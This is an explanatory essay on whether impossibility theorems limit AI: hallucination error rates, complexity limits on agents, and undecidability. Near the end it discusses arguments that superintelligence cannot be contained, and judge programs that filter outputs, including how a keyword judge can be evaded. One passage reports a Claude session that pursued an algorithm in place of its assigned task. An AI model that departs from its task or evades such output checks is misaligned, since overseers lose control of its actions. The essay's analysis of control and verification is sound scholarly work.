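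Developers' own tests are often harder to convert into an error rate for ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI checks whether the new model's reply contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. It reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that error rates on this test should be much higher than in normal use. The comparison may also favor the newer model, because the test uses conversations in which older models had already failed. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI doesn't always properly explain in the card how it ran its evaluations.

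### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

A test can also change the error rate by requiring a model to be right repeatedly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill but might rename the characters or rearrange the picture. The models answered each question six times, without a search engine or other tools.

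The Google researchers used these answers to calculate how often a model would be right on a single try, on four tries at the same question, and on four tries at each of the four questions in a group.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Sixteen tries across a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
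| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the sixteen-try measure. A drop is expected because one failure in sixteen tries fails the group. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being right on every try, it would get all sixteen right only 70% of the time. Its actual score is much higher because its failures are concentrated in a few questions. How often users see errors therefore depends on how often they ask questions of that kind, and can range from almost never to constantly. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

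Even the single-try figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required at least three out of four people to solve it. On the remaining questions, individual people answered correctly 90.8% of the time, and the reviewers attributed all the wrong answers to human error.

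About 73% of the models' wrong answers were mistakes in visual perception, mainly misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. Another 8% came from answering the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, such as giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had been changed. People and models found different things hard. On the larger pool of candidate questions, people did worst at mathematics and following procedures (76%) and best at vision (84%). On the final set, the models scored 98% on the original mathematics questions and 83% on the visual ones.

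These errors are hard to connect to any of the theorems about hallucination. The number of mugs in a picture is computable, and it isn't an arbitrary fact that a model had to find in its training data. The leading models also have the ability the questions require, since in essentially every group they got at least one question right on most tries.

### Questions about voting

Before the November 2026 midterm elections in the United States, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The errors in this test mattered more to the people who might receive them. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

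In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story. Errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day, appeared in 5.9%. A headline writer could present either number as the error rate.

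Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. The other four averaged about 7%, assuming every chatbot answered the same number of questions. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version.

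Kalai and Vempala's lower bound would be a poor explanation for these mistakes. It assumes that the world doesn't change, but election deadlines do, and an outdated answer may once have been correct. Several of the products tested, including Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, also search the web before answering, so they don't rely only on what a model learned in training.

None of the hallucination rates above counts omissions, which matter a great deal in summaries. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study of first-year medical students who revised their clinical notes with the help of AI drafts. The quality of the students' notes generally held up, but the drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted, which a draft can do without containing any false statements. Axios also raises the concern that people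 may stop checking once a system is right often enough, in which case a lower error rate would reduce the harm less than it seems to.

### Why a shared theorem can't set the rates

The diagonal theorem of Xu and colleagues applies equally to o4-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini and every chatbot in the voting test, so it can't explain why one of them is wrong three times as often as another. A theorem that covers every system could at most set a minimum error rate for all of them, and that minimum could be no higher than the lowest rate any of them achieves. On SimpleQA it would have to be zero, because a model that abstained on every question would make no errors.

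The statistical lower bound allows for more variation in error rates between models, because it depends on the training data and on δ, the measure of miscalibration, and both differ from one model to the next. But to explain the gap between two assistants, one would have to measure both for each assistant and also account for errors unrelated to rare facts.

Comparing a single model at different settings gives even stronger evidence. Kelly and colleagues ran many of the models at different levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. On the sixteen-try measure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% at low effort and 67.6% at the highest. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 8.0% with minimal reasoning to 44.7% at high effort. Each model's training data, and therefore the share of facts that appear in it only once, was the same at every setting.

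A model's measured error rate depends as much on the questions as on the settings. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on AA-Omniscience and ninth on Humanity's First Exam. Claude also had the highest reported error rate of the chatbots in the voting test, although that test may have used a different version. Claude has no single hallucination rate that a theorem could explain.

### Where the theory does predict something

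The statistical theory is better at predicting how errors change with the training data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this on datasets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. Their "monofact rate" is the share of facts seen exactly once. Kalai and Vempala subtract miscalibration from this rate to get their lower bound.

The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Every training record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, taken from the film database IMDb. An output counted as a hallucination if it wasn't a true record, such as one with the right actor and film but the wrong director. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The bound permits a rate well below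 100% here because miscalibration rose along with the monofact rate.

Some of these errors probably occur because the models are crude. A model that uses only the previous item will sometimes combine parts of different records, however often each record appears in its training data. Miao and Kearns report that models which use more of the preceding items memorise better and hallucinate less, though they found the same overall relationship in those models.

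Next, they held the monofact rate fixed and disturbed calibration by giving some training records extra weight. Doing this for about 6% of the records halved hallucination in some cases. The effect disappeared when they did it for all the records, because weighting everything equally leaves the proportions unchanged.

They then fine-tuned four transformer models on invented biographies, with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower monofact rates again went with fewer hallucinations. With the smallest model, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times at the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%, while accuracy at completing prompts stayed about the same. Training without the repetition kept improving that accuracy but left hallucination higher.

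In the GPT-2 models, by contrast, repeating examples at the end of training increased hallucinations, while repeating them at the beginning reduced hallucinations by 8% to 10%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that the theorem is not a method for reducing errors.

Miao and Kearns considered replacing the inequality with an equation for calculating the hallucination rate from the monofact rate and miscalibration. The coefficients varied too much with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so Miao and Kearns treated the bound as a guide to the direction of change. Even the evidence for that direction comes from small, old models that generated structured facts. It gives good reason to expect a model to invent more about rarely mentioned people than about famous ones, at least when it has to answer. It doesn't predict the score of a current assistant that can abstain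 or look things up.

### What low and high rates can show

The diagonal theorem is consistent with any measured error rate, so such rates can neither refute nor confirm it. The errors it guarantees may occur only against a constructed ground truth, which means that even a model with a perfect score on every benchmark ever written would be consistent with the theorem, as would a model that got every question wrong.

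The statistical bound is more closely tied to measurement, but it is also a proved result. Suppose somebody measured the singleton rate and δ for a base model, calculated a lower bound of 18% for its error rate on questions about birthdays, and then found a rate of 5%. Unless the training sample was unlucky (the theorem allows a small chance of this), either a measurement was wrong or the case didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. For example, the questions might have concerned celebrities more often than the training text did. Finding a mismatch like that would be useful, because it would show that the theorem doesn't describe this use of the model, but it wouldn't affect the proof.

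The bound would also hold if the measured rate were 60%, or any other rate above 18%. The 42 percentage points above the bound would need a different explanation, such as poor training or a tendency to guess. To find out how much of the error comes from rare facts, a researcher would have to vary how often those facts appear in the training data and measure the effect, as Miao and Kearns did.

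## Do complexity theorems show that AI agents cannot do hard tasks?

Complexity theorems do not show this, because they limit what a language model can do with a fixed amount of computation, such as the work behind a single token. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a programming language, so its total computation isn't fixed. Several of the theorems also depend on unproved conjectures, and in October 2026 two of the most widely used conjectures in the field turned out to be false.

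### The verdict on perceptrons

Long before language models existed, people were treating theorems about one part of a system as if they applied to the whole system. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the simple neural networks that Frank Rosenblatt had developed in the late 1950s. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold.

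Such a machine can't compute "exclusive or", which means answering "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. With both switches off, the total is 0 and the answer should be "no", so t can't be negative. With one switch on, the answer should be "yes", so a and b must each be greater than t. But then a + b is also greater than t, and the perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both switches are on.

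Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons that first pass an image through a set of fixed detectors. For example, a perceptron can compute whether the number of black dots is odd only if at least one detector covers the whole image. These proofs cover networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Adding a second layer makes it easy to compute exclusive or. One unit detects that at least one switch is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit turns on if the first is active and the second isn't. Minsky and Papert expected the extension to more layers to be "sterile", but they didn't prove it.

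Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examines how the field remembered *Perceptrons*. In the official version, Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks could make no further progress and that researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran attributes this version to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach based on explicit rules, whose proponents needed to establish its legitimacy and had their own system for allocating resources. He finds that researchers had considerable room to interpret the proofs differently. The field rewrote its official history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s, though the theorems hadn't changed.

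Papert was wary of the standard account. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on The Daily Papert, he calls it a romantic story with "fairytale resonances" that assigns him a role. The case shows that people used a correct proof about single-layer networks to argue against networks it didn't cover. But the book was not the only reason that research on neural networks declined, so the case is not evidence that one overread theorem held back a field for years.

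### The work behind one token

A more recent argument starts from the amount of arithmetic a language model does for each token, which depends on the length of the text so far, not on how hard the question is. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) estimates this at about N² × d operations for an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers. The N² comes from attention, the part of a transformer that compares every token with every other. In the paper's example, a small Llama model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on prompts of 17 tokens, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an equation.

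They then apply the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Loosely, the theorem is that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. For instance, there are problems they can solve in about n³ steps but not in about n². Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than the length of the prompt, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response".

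The time hierarchy theorem shows that such problems exist, but not that any particular task is one of them. A task may have a faster solution than the usual one. Sikka and Sikka give the example of multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers), which takes n³ multiplications by the textbook method, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81.

Sikka and Sikka's comparison also measures length in two ways, by rows in the matrices and by tokens in the prompt. Two 100-by-100 matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so a prompt that lists them has at least 20,000 tokens. The textbook method needs a million multiplications. Their formula gives at least 400 million operations for one pass over the prompt, even before multiplying by d. A model may well get the product wrong, but the number of operations doesn't explain why.

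A bigger problem is that the argument applies a limit on each token to the whole answer. A model can write as many tokens as its developer and its memory allow. The Llama figure works out at about 6.4 billion operations per token, so at that rate an answer of 10,000 tokens would involve about 64 trillion. The model has to write 10,000 numbers anyway to give the product of the two matrices.

An agent can write a ten-line program and run it, so that the computer performs the n³ steps and the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic token by token. Sikka and Sikka include agents in their theorem, but their proof covers only a model working alone. They acknowledge that several models working together can do more, and they mention systems that combine a model with more rigorous methods. For one of the remedies, they cite the website of Vianai Systems, Vishal Sikka's company.

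Sikka and Sikka also use "hallucinate" in an unusual way. They count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model didn't carry out the required computation, so their theorem doesn't imply that the model's answers are wrong.

Sikka and Sikka also argue that a second agent can't reliably check the first one's work, because checking is often harder than doing the task. Their example is a claim that a certain route is the shortest through 20 cities. Checking it against every alternative would mean examining about 60 quadrillion routes. But they reach this figure by ruling out shortcuts, and the Held–Karp algorithm, a well-known exact method, needs only about 420 million steps. For other tasks, such as a sudoku, checking an answer is far easier than finding one.

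### From "a certain complexity" to "functional work"

The paper drew little attention until Wired featured it in January 2026. Futurism then published Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. Sikka and Sikka write about tasks "beyond a certain complexity", and Landymore adds that this level of complexity is "pretty low".

Whether n³ counts as low complexity depends on who or what does the computation. When n is 1,000, n³ is a billion steps, which is routine for a computer but infeasible for a person working by hand. The headline's reasoning would also imply that an accountant without a calculator is mathematically incapable of functional work. Sikka and Sikka mention everyday jobs for agents, such as booking travel and filing taxes, but don't show that these jobs require n³ steps.

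Vishal Sikka encouraged the stronger interpretation. He told Wired, "There is no way they can be reliable," and agreed that people should forget about agents running nuclear power plants. But he also said in the interview that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations", which Landymore quotes at the end of the article. An agent is a language model with such components around it, so this concession removes most of the support for the headline.

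### What one pass can't do

Sikka and Sikka derive their limit from a count of operations. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) instead derives an explicit error rate from how much information can pass through one layer of a transformer. Suppose a prompt states who everyone's mother is and what every mother does for a living, and asks for the profession of John's mother. Answering requires two lookups in sequence, which mathematicians call function composition.

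The proof treats the layer as a conversation among three people. Grace knows the mothers, Faye knows the professions, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Faye doesn't know which mother matters, so she must describe the whole list of professions, which takes n log n bits for n people (with logarithms to base 2). In a layer with H attention heads (units that each perform attention separately), d numbers per head and p bits per number, her message has room for only H(d + 1)p bits. If that is less than n log n, Xavier will sometimes be wrong. Over random lists and questions, his error rate is at least

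(n log n − H(d + 1)p) ÷ (3n log n).

For a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the message can hold about 198,000 bits. The bound then implies no errors for lists of up to about 14,000 people. The layer must be wrong at least 10% of the time for 20,000 people and at least 29% of the time for 100,000. This minimum error rate never exceeds a third, however long the list.

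Few impossibility theorems about language models give such a clear rate, but this one applies only to a single layer, and commercial models have dozens. Peng and colleagues omit that condition in their introduction, where they write that language models ought to compose functions reliably and that "we prove that they cannot". In their discussion, they note that the results "break down for multiple layers" and describe complexity results of this sort as "mere warnings".

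Peng and colleagues also note that a model can get around the difficulty with a chain of thought, which is text it writes before its final answer. It can write "John's mother is Helen" and then look up Helen. For a long series of dependent lookups, they prove that the number of written steps a single layer needs grows at least as fast as the square root of the list's length, so a list four times as long doubles the minimum.

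### How much a chain of thought adds

Reasoning models routinely write long chains of thought. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this overcomes the limit they describe, though they present the doubt as an intuition that they plan to analyse more rigorously. Their first reason is that each token still comes from the same limited operation, and a single reasoning step may need more computation than that operation provides. Their second is that a model's token budget for reasoning is far smaller than many tasks require.

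The first reason overlooks that a hard step can be divided into easier ones. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Each step is easy, even when the whole computation is hard, because the machine only reads a few symbols, changes them and moves along its tapes. The problems a transformer can solve therefore depend on how many tokens it writes before answering.

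| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of circuits with a fixed number of layers |
| About log n | At most, problems that need very little memory |
| About n | At least every task for a machine with a fixed number of internal states |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

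Tracking five cups while somebody shuffles them is a task of the third kind. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses the mathematical version of this task, composing rearrangements of five objects. Most specialists believe that circuits with a fixed number of layers can't do it for arbitrarily long shuffles. A transformer with a chain of thought can do it by writing down the order of the cups after every move.

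These positive theorems have conditions too. Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture, and they let the precision of the model's numbers grow with the length of the text. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that the theory allows inputs of any length, while real models have a large but fixed limit on how much text they can process.

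Sikka and Sikka's second reason, the token budget, is therefore stronger than the first, but it is a fact about today's products, not a theorem. They cite an experiment by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on large versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked disks between pegs. A stack of 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, and a model that has to write out each one may well exceed its token budget. If it can run code, it can instead write a program of a few lines that prints them all.

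### Can a machine learn to behave like a person?

Another argument is about whether anyone can build a human-like system by training it on data. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. Dr Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution of situations paired with human behaviour, and has to find a program, no longer than a given limit, that behaves suitably in new situations slightly more often than chance. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours suit a situation, for example, the program has to choose one of those 10 slightly more than 1% of the time. The paper concludes that even this is intractable, which means, roughly, that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem.

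The proof relies on a problem that complexity theorists already considered intractable. The problem starts with a set of labelled examples and a guarantee that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true. A method that always learned whenever learning was possible would solve this problem, because an engineer could apply it to the examples and check whether the resulting program beat chance.

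Radboud University announced the paper in a press release. ScienceBlog reprinted it as *Team claims human-level AI is impossible*, and the full headline ended with "ever". In the release, van Rooij calls creating human-level artificial general intelligence "impossible", though the opening paragraph only describes technology companies' claims as unlikely to come true. The Dutch trade publication Computable (2024) reported that there would never be enough computing power. But "intractable" describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't tell us how much computing power a problem of any particular size needs, including one the size of human behaviour.

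Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a more serious gap. The examples come from human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof they may come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The theorem therefore shows that no efficient method learns from every such distribution, but it doesn't show that learning fails on human behaviour. The diagonal argument about hallucination has the same weakness.

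Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "image recognition on ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it more than a decade ago. The proof would also show that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable, although that task is trivial.

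Van Rooij has defended the assumption by stressing that the distributions aren't completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from them efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this condition still allows too much, including behaviour generated by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can learn the pattern from examples. But human behaviour has a lot of structure. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, follows the rules of chess.

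One could try to repair the argument by saying that people can carry out any algorithm, including unlearnable ones, so human behaviour does include the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts this because people have limited working memory and usually do long calculations with pen and paper. If the data include the written steps, learning may become much easier. He adds that the program for any algorithm people actually carry out may already be in the training data.

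Guerzhoy's objection to the proof succeeds. He shows that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved human-like behaviour to be unlearnable, but he doesn't show or claim that it is learnable. A successful proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

### When the conjecture falls

The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is also conditional. It relies on a problem being NP-hard, and specialists believe, but have not proved, that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution. Peng and colleagues show that transformers with any fixed number of layers can't reliably solve certain problems on long enough prompts, such as deciding whether a series of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. Their theorem assumes that L ≠ NL, a conjecture about what computers can do with very little memory, and that the model answers immediately. In the idealised setting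 of Merrill and Sabharwal, a transformer can solve the same problem with a chain of thought.

Specialists' confidence in a conjecture is evidence for it, but in October 2026 two conjectures that many had relied on turned out to be false. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of work had produced only small savings. The other concerned all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. The standard methods take about n³ steps for n points. Researchers had conjectured that no algorithm could lower either exponent.

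Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered both exponents, to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Their algorithm computes only chosen entries of the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. It uses a known fast multiplication method but skips the steps that contribute only to unwanted entries. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, soon gave a shorter proof with smaller reductions in the exponents.

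In practice, the improvement is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n², and this comparison ignores constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams say are enormous. But the size of the improvement doesn't matter for the theorems that depended on the conjectures. Researchers had shown for many problems that a substantially faster solution would also give a faster solution to 3SUM or shortest paths. As long as faster solutions to those two seemed unlikely, substantially faster solutions to the others seemed unlikely too.

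Some of these problems are equivalent to 3SUM or shortest paths and now have faster algorithms, such as comparing two tree-shaped structures, which biologists do with RNA. Others are only known to be at least as hard as those two. For example, nobody has a substantially faster way to decide whether three of n points lie on a line, but the refuted conjecture is no longer a reason to think that none exists. When a conjecture fails, any lower bound that depended on it becomes an open question again, and the problem may still be hard.

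One of the affected results directly concerns language models. Van den Brand, Song and Zhou devised a way to update attention when part of the input changes, without recalculating everything, and showed that it was the best possible if a related conjecture held. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refute part of that conjecture, so the claim of optimality needs a different proof over part of the range. *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172* (2026) widens that part of the range.

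The new algorithm doesn't change most lower bounds on attention. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) notes that nearly all the earlier bounds depend on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about logical formulas that the algorithm doesn't affect. These bounds concern how long attention takes to compute and don't imply that a model's answers are wrong.

### A hard task that an agent did

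Sikka and Sikka list all-pairs shortest paths among the tasks they consider too complex for a language model, but a language model found the algorithm that beats the standard methods for it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams report that an Anthropic employee was using an internal version of Claude to investigate open problems in cryptography. The model's task was to verify and improve certain constructions, but it developed the new algorithm instead, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result.

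The discovery doesn't contradict the time hierarchy theorem, which limits how fast anyone can solve certain problems, not who can find the solution. But it shows that a limit on one token implies little about a session of 16 million tokens. It is also relevant to whether agents can check work. After the researchers finished the paper, Anthropic used a model to write the paper's main results in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. Finding such a proof may take a lot of reasoning, but Lean checks it mechanically.

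People still played a large part in the simplified proof. Karingula and Lovett report that a large group of AI agents explored strategies and possible simplifications, while the two of them directed the investigation and evaluated the arguments.

We can't infer a success rate from one discovery, because Anthropic had a reason to publicise this session and the paper doesn't report how many others failed. Success on a problem that experts had worked on for decades also doesn't mean that an agent will be reliable on easier ones. Kelly and colleagues found that leading models still miscount the objects in a picture, though counting them takes very few steps.

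## Does undecidability mean that no AI system or AI proof can be checked?

No. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single program answers it correctly for every input, but people can answer it for particular inputs, and engineers routinely prove things about particular programs. Checking a finished mathematical proof is easier, because a program such as Lean only has to confirm that each step follows the rules.

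### Why no program can check every program

Turing's proof about the halting problem starts with the assumption that a perfect checker exists, one that correctly reports whether any program will halt or run forever. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker reports that it will halt, and halts if the checker reports that it will run forever. Either way the checker is wrong about this program, so no perfect checker can exist.

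*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the checker to a librarian's catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up her own book and does the opposite of what it predicts.

The undecidability proof, like the diagonal proof about hallucination, builds a program that defeats one particular checker. A different checker might be right about that program, but the same method would produce another program that defeats it.

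Rice's theorem extends the result to any question about what a program does, as long as the answer is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others. One such question is whether a program ever prints the letter X. To find out whether some program P halts, a programmer could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints X. The new program prints X if and only if P halts, so a method that could always tell whether a program prints X would solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't cover questions about the code itself, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines, which anyone can answer by counting.

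Neither theorem prevents proofs about one program. Anyone can see that a program consisting of the single instruction "print X" prints X.

### Tools that refuse what they can't settle

A compiler, which turns code into a form that a computer can run, often has to check something undecidable, such as whether a program ever uses a variable before it has a value. Suppose a Java program sets x to 1 if n is greater than 5, then prints x if n is greater than 5. The program never prints x before x has a value, but the Java compiler rejects it because it doesn't compare the two conditions. The programmer can fix this by giving x a starting value.

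The Linux operating system takes the same approach to small programs that users load into its core. A verifier accepts a program only if it can establish that the program will finish and use only permitted memory. Rice's theorem implies that any such tool must either reject some harmless programs or accept some harmful ones. Designers choose to reject some harmless programs, and programmers rewrite the rejected code.

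In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) suggests other uses for formal proof, such as showing that a set of security policies is consistent or that a smart contract (a program that carries out an agreement automatically) can't create liability above a certain amount. He considers these easier than formalising mathematical research.

### A theorem about predicting harm

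*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to dangerous AI. It describes a program, HaltHarm, that runs any chosen Turing machine and then harms people, so it causes harm only if the chosen machine halts. A checker that could always determine whether a program will harm people would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

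This proof does not depend on intelligence. The same argument works if "harms people" becomes "prints a receipt", and it then shows that no checker can determine, for every program, whether the program prints a receipt. Alfonseca and colleagues connect the result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input and that its language includes an operation that harms people, but a laptop connected to a weapon would nearly meet that description.

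Their definition of containment is also demanding, since a control strategy must stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. Leaving the machine switched off doesn't count as containment, because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem rules out a strategy that always meets both requirements, but still allows one that blocks every action it can't confirm is harmless, though the machine might then be much less useful.

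Alfonseca and colleagues state some of these limits. They explain that Turing's result rules out predicting what every program will do, but still allows predictions about some programs. They also write that in the best case a checker would have "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Neither remark appears in the preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016). Some error is unavoidable only if the checker has to answer "yes" or "no" every time, and a checker that may refuse to answer need never pass a harmful program.

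They reject the usual solution, which is to restrict what kinds of program people may run. One reason they give is that programmers would write a superintelligent machine in a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any computation. But some programs in such languages can be checked. C is Turing-complete, and in 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that the C code of seL4, the core of a small operating system, meets its specification. Their other reason, that the machine would take the state of the world as its input, is stronger. Nobody has a precise specification of "harms people" to check such a machine against, though computability theory doesn't show that writing one is impossible.

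Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard prediction is with about 40 Turing machines that have only five internal states, but that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration settled whether the last of the five-state machines halt, with a computer-checked proof. No single method works for machines of every size, but people can still settle one size at a time, though the work required grows without limit.

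The publicity presented a theorem about prediction as a result about control. The Max Planck Society announced that "algorithms cannot contain a harmful artificial intelligence" under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. Neuroscience News' *We Wouldn't Be Able to Control Super Intelligent Machines* added a summary that called control "fundamentally impossible for humans", although the proof concerns algorithms. The headlines of ProcessOnline's *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable* (2021) and IO+'s *'Superintelligent machines are uncontrollable'* were equally broad. The text that Neuroscience News reprinted states much more accurately, near the end, that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would do harm. IMDEA Networks, a co-author's institute, chose a milder headline, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*.

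### Building from parts already proved safe

Melo and colleagues accept the theorem but stress that it concerns an "arbitrary" AI system. Nobody can check every system that someone might build, but a developer can start with parts that have a proved property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, a neural network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat might output 1.3, which isn't a probability. The developer can add a final step that turns anything above 1 into 1 and anything below 0 into 0. The output is then always between 0 and 1, and the developer can know this without analysing the network.

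They apply the same idea to alignment, which here means that a system's outputs meet a stated standard. A second program, the judge, inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system can't produce anything the judge rejects.

This works only if the model halts, since the judge needs an output to inspect. A standard neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations, but an agent that runs a model in a loop might not. The preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

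If a model halts and its inputs have a fixed size, a developer could in principle check every input, but there are usually far too many. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2^784 forms, or about 10^236.

Melo and colleagues also write that making sure a system halts makes its other properties decidable, but this is true only if the size of its inputs is limited. Consider a program that reads a number n, runs some Turing machine for n steps, and prints "bad" if the machine has halted by then and "good" if it hasn't. The program always halts, but it prints "bad" for some n exactly when the Turing machine eventually halts. A method that could always determine whether such programs ever print "bad" would therefore solve the halting problem. Real models have a maximum input size, so this affects the general claim more than its application.

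Defining the judge is a bigger difficulty. A judge that rejects any text containing the word "poison" is easy to write, but it would block first-aid advice about poisoning and pass a dangerous recipe that used other words. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is the main practical problem, and write in the preprint that decidability "is not a solution for the alignment problem".

A more recent paper, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), states its main conditions in its summary. It argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AGI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". A verifier that fails to certify some safe systems is incomplete, but it can still be infallible and fast. The result also extends to finite hardware, but there it rules out only a single method that works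 for all finite configurations, not a proof about a particular machine.

### Two preprints with sweeping conclusions

*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) draws much broader conclusions. A corollary called "AI Safety Research Impossibility" states that any AI system able to solve the alignment problem must itself be unaligned. Other corollaries rule out automated safety verification and complete interpretability. The argument uses geometry instead of undecidability.

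1. Almost every smooth function is densely filled with "catastrophes", where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output.
2. Neural networks are universal approximators, which means that a large enough network can come as close as desired to any continuous function, including these.
3. Any useful network therefore has catastrophes almost everywhere.
4. Any system that checks such networks must be a universal approximator too, so it is also unsafe.

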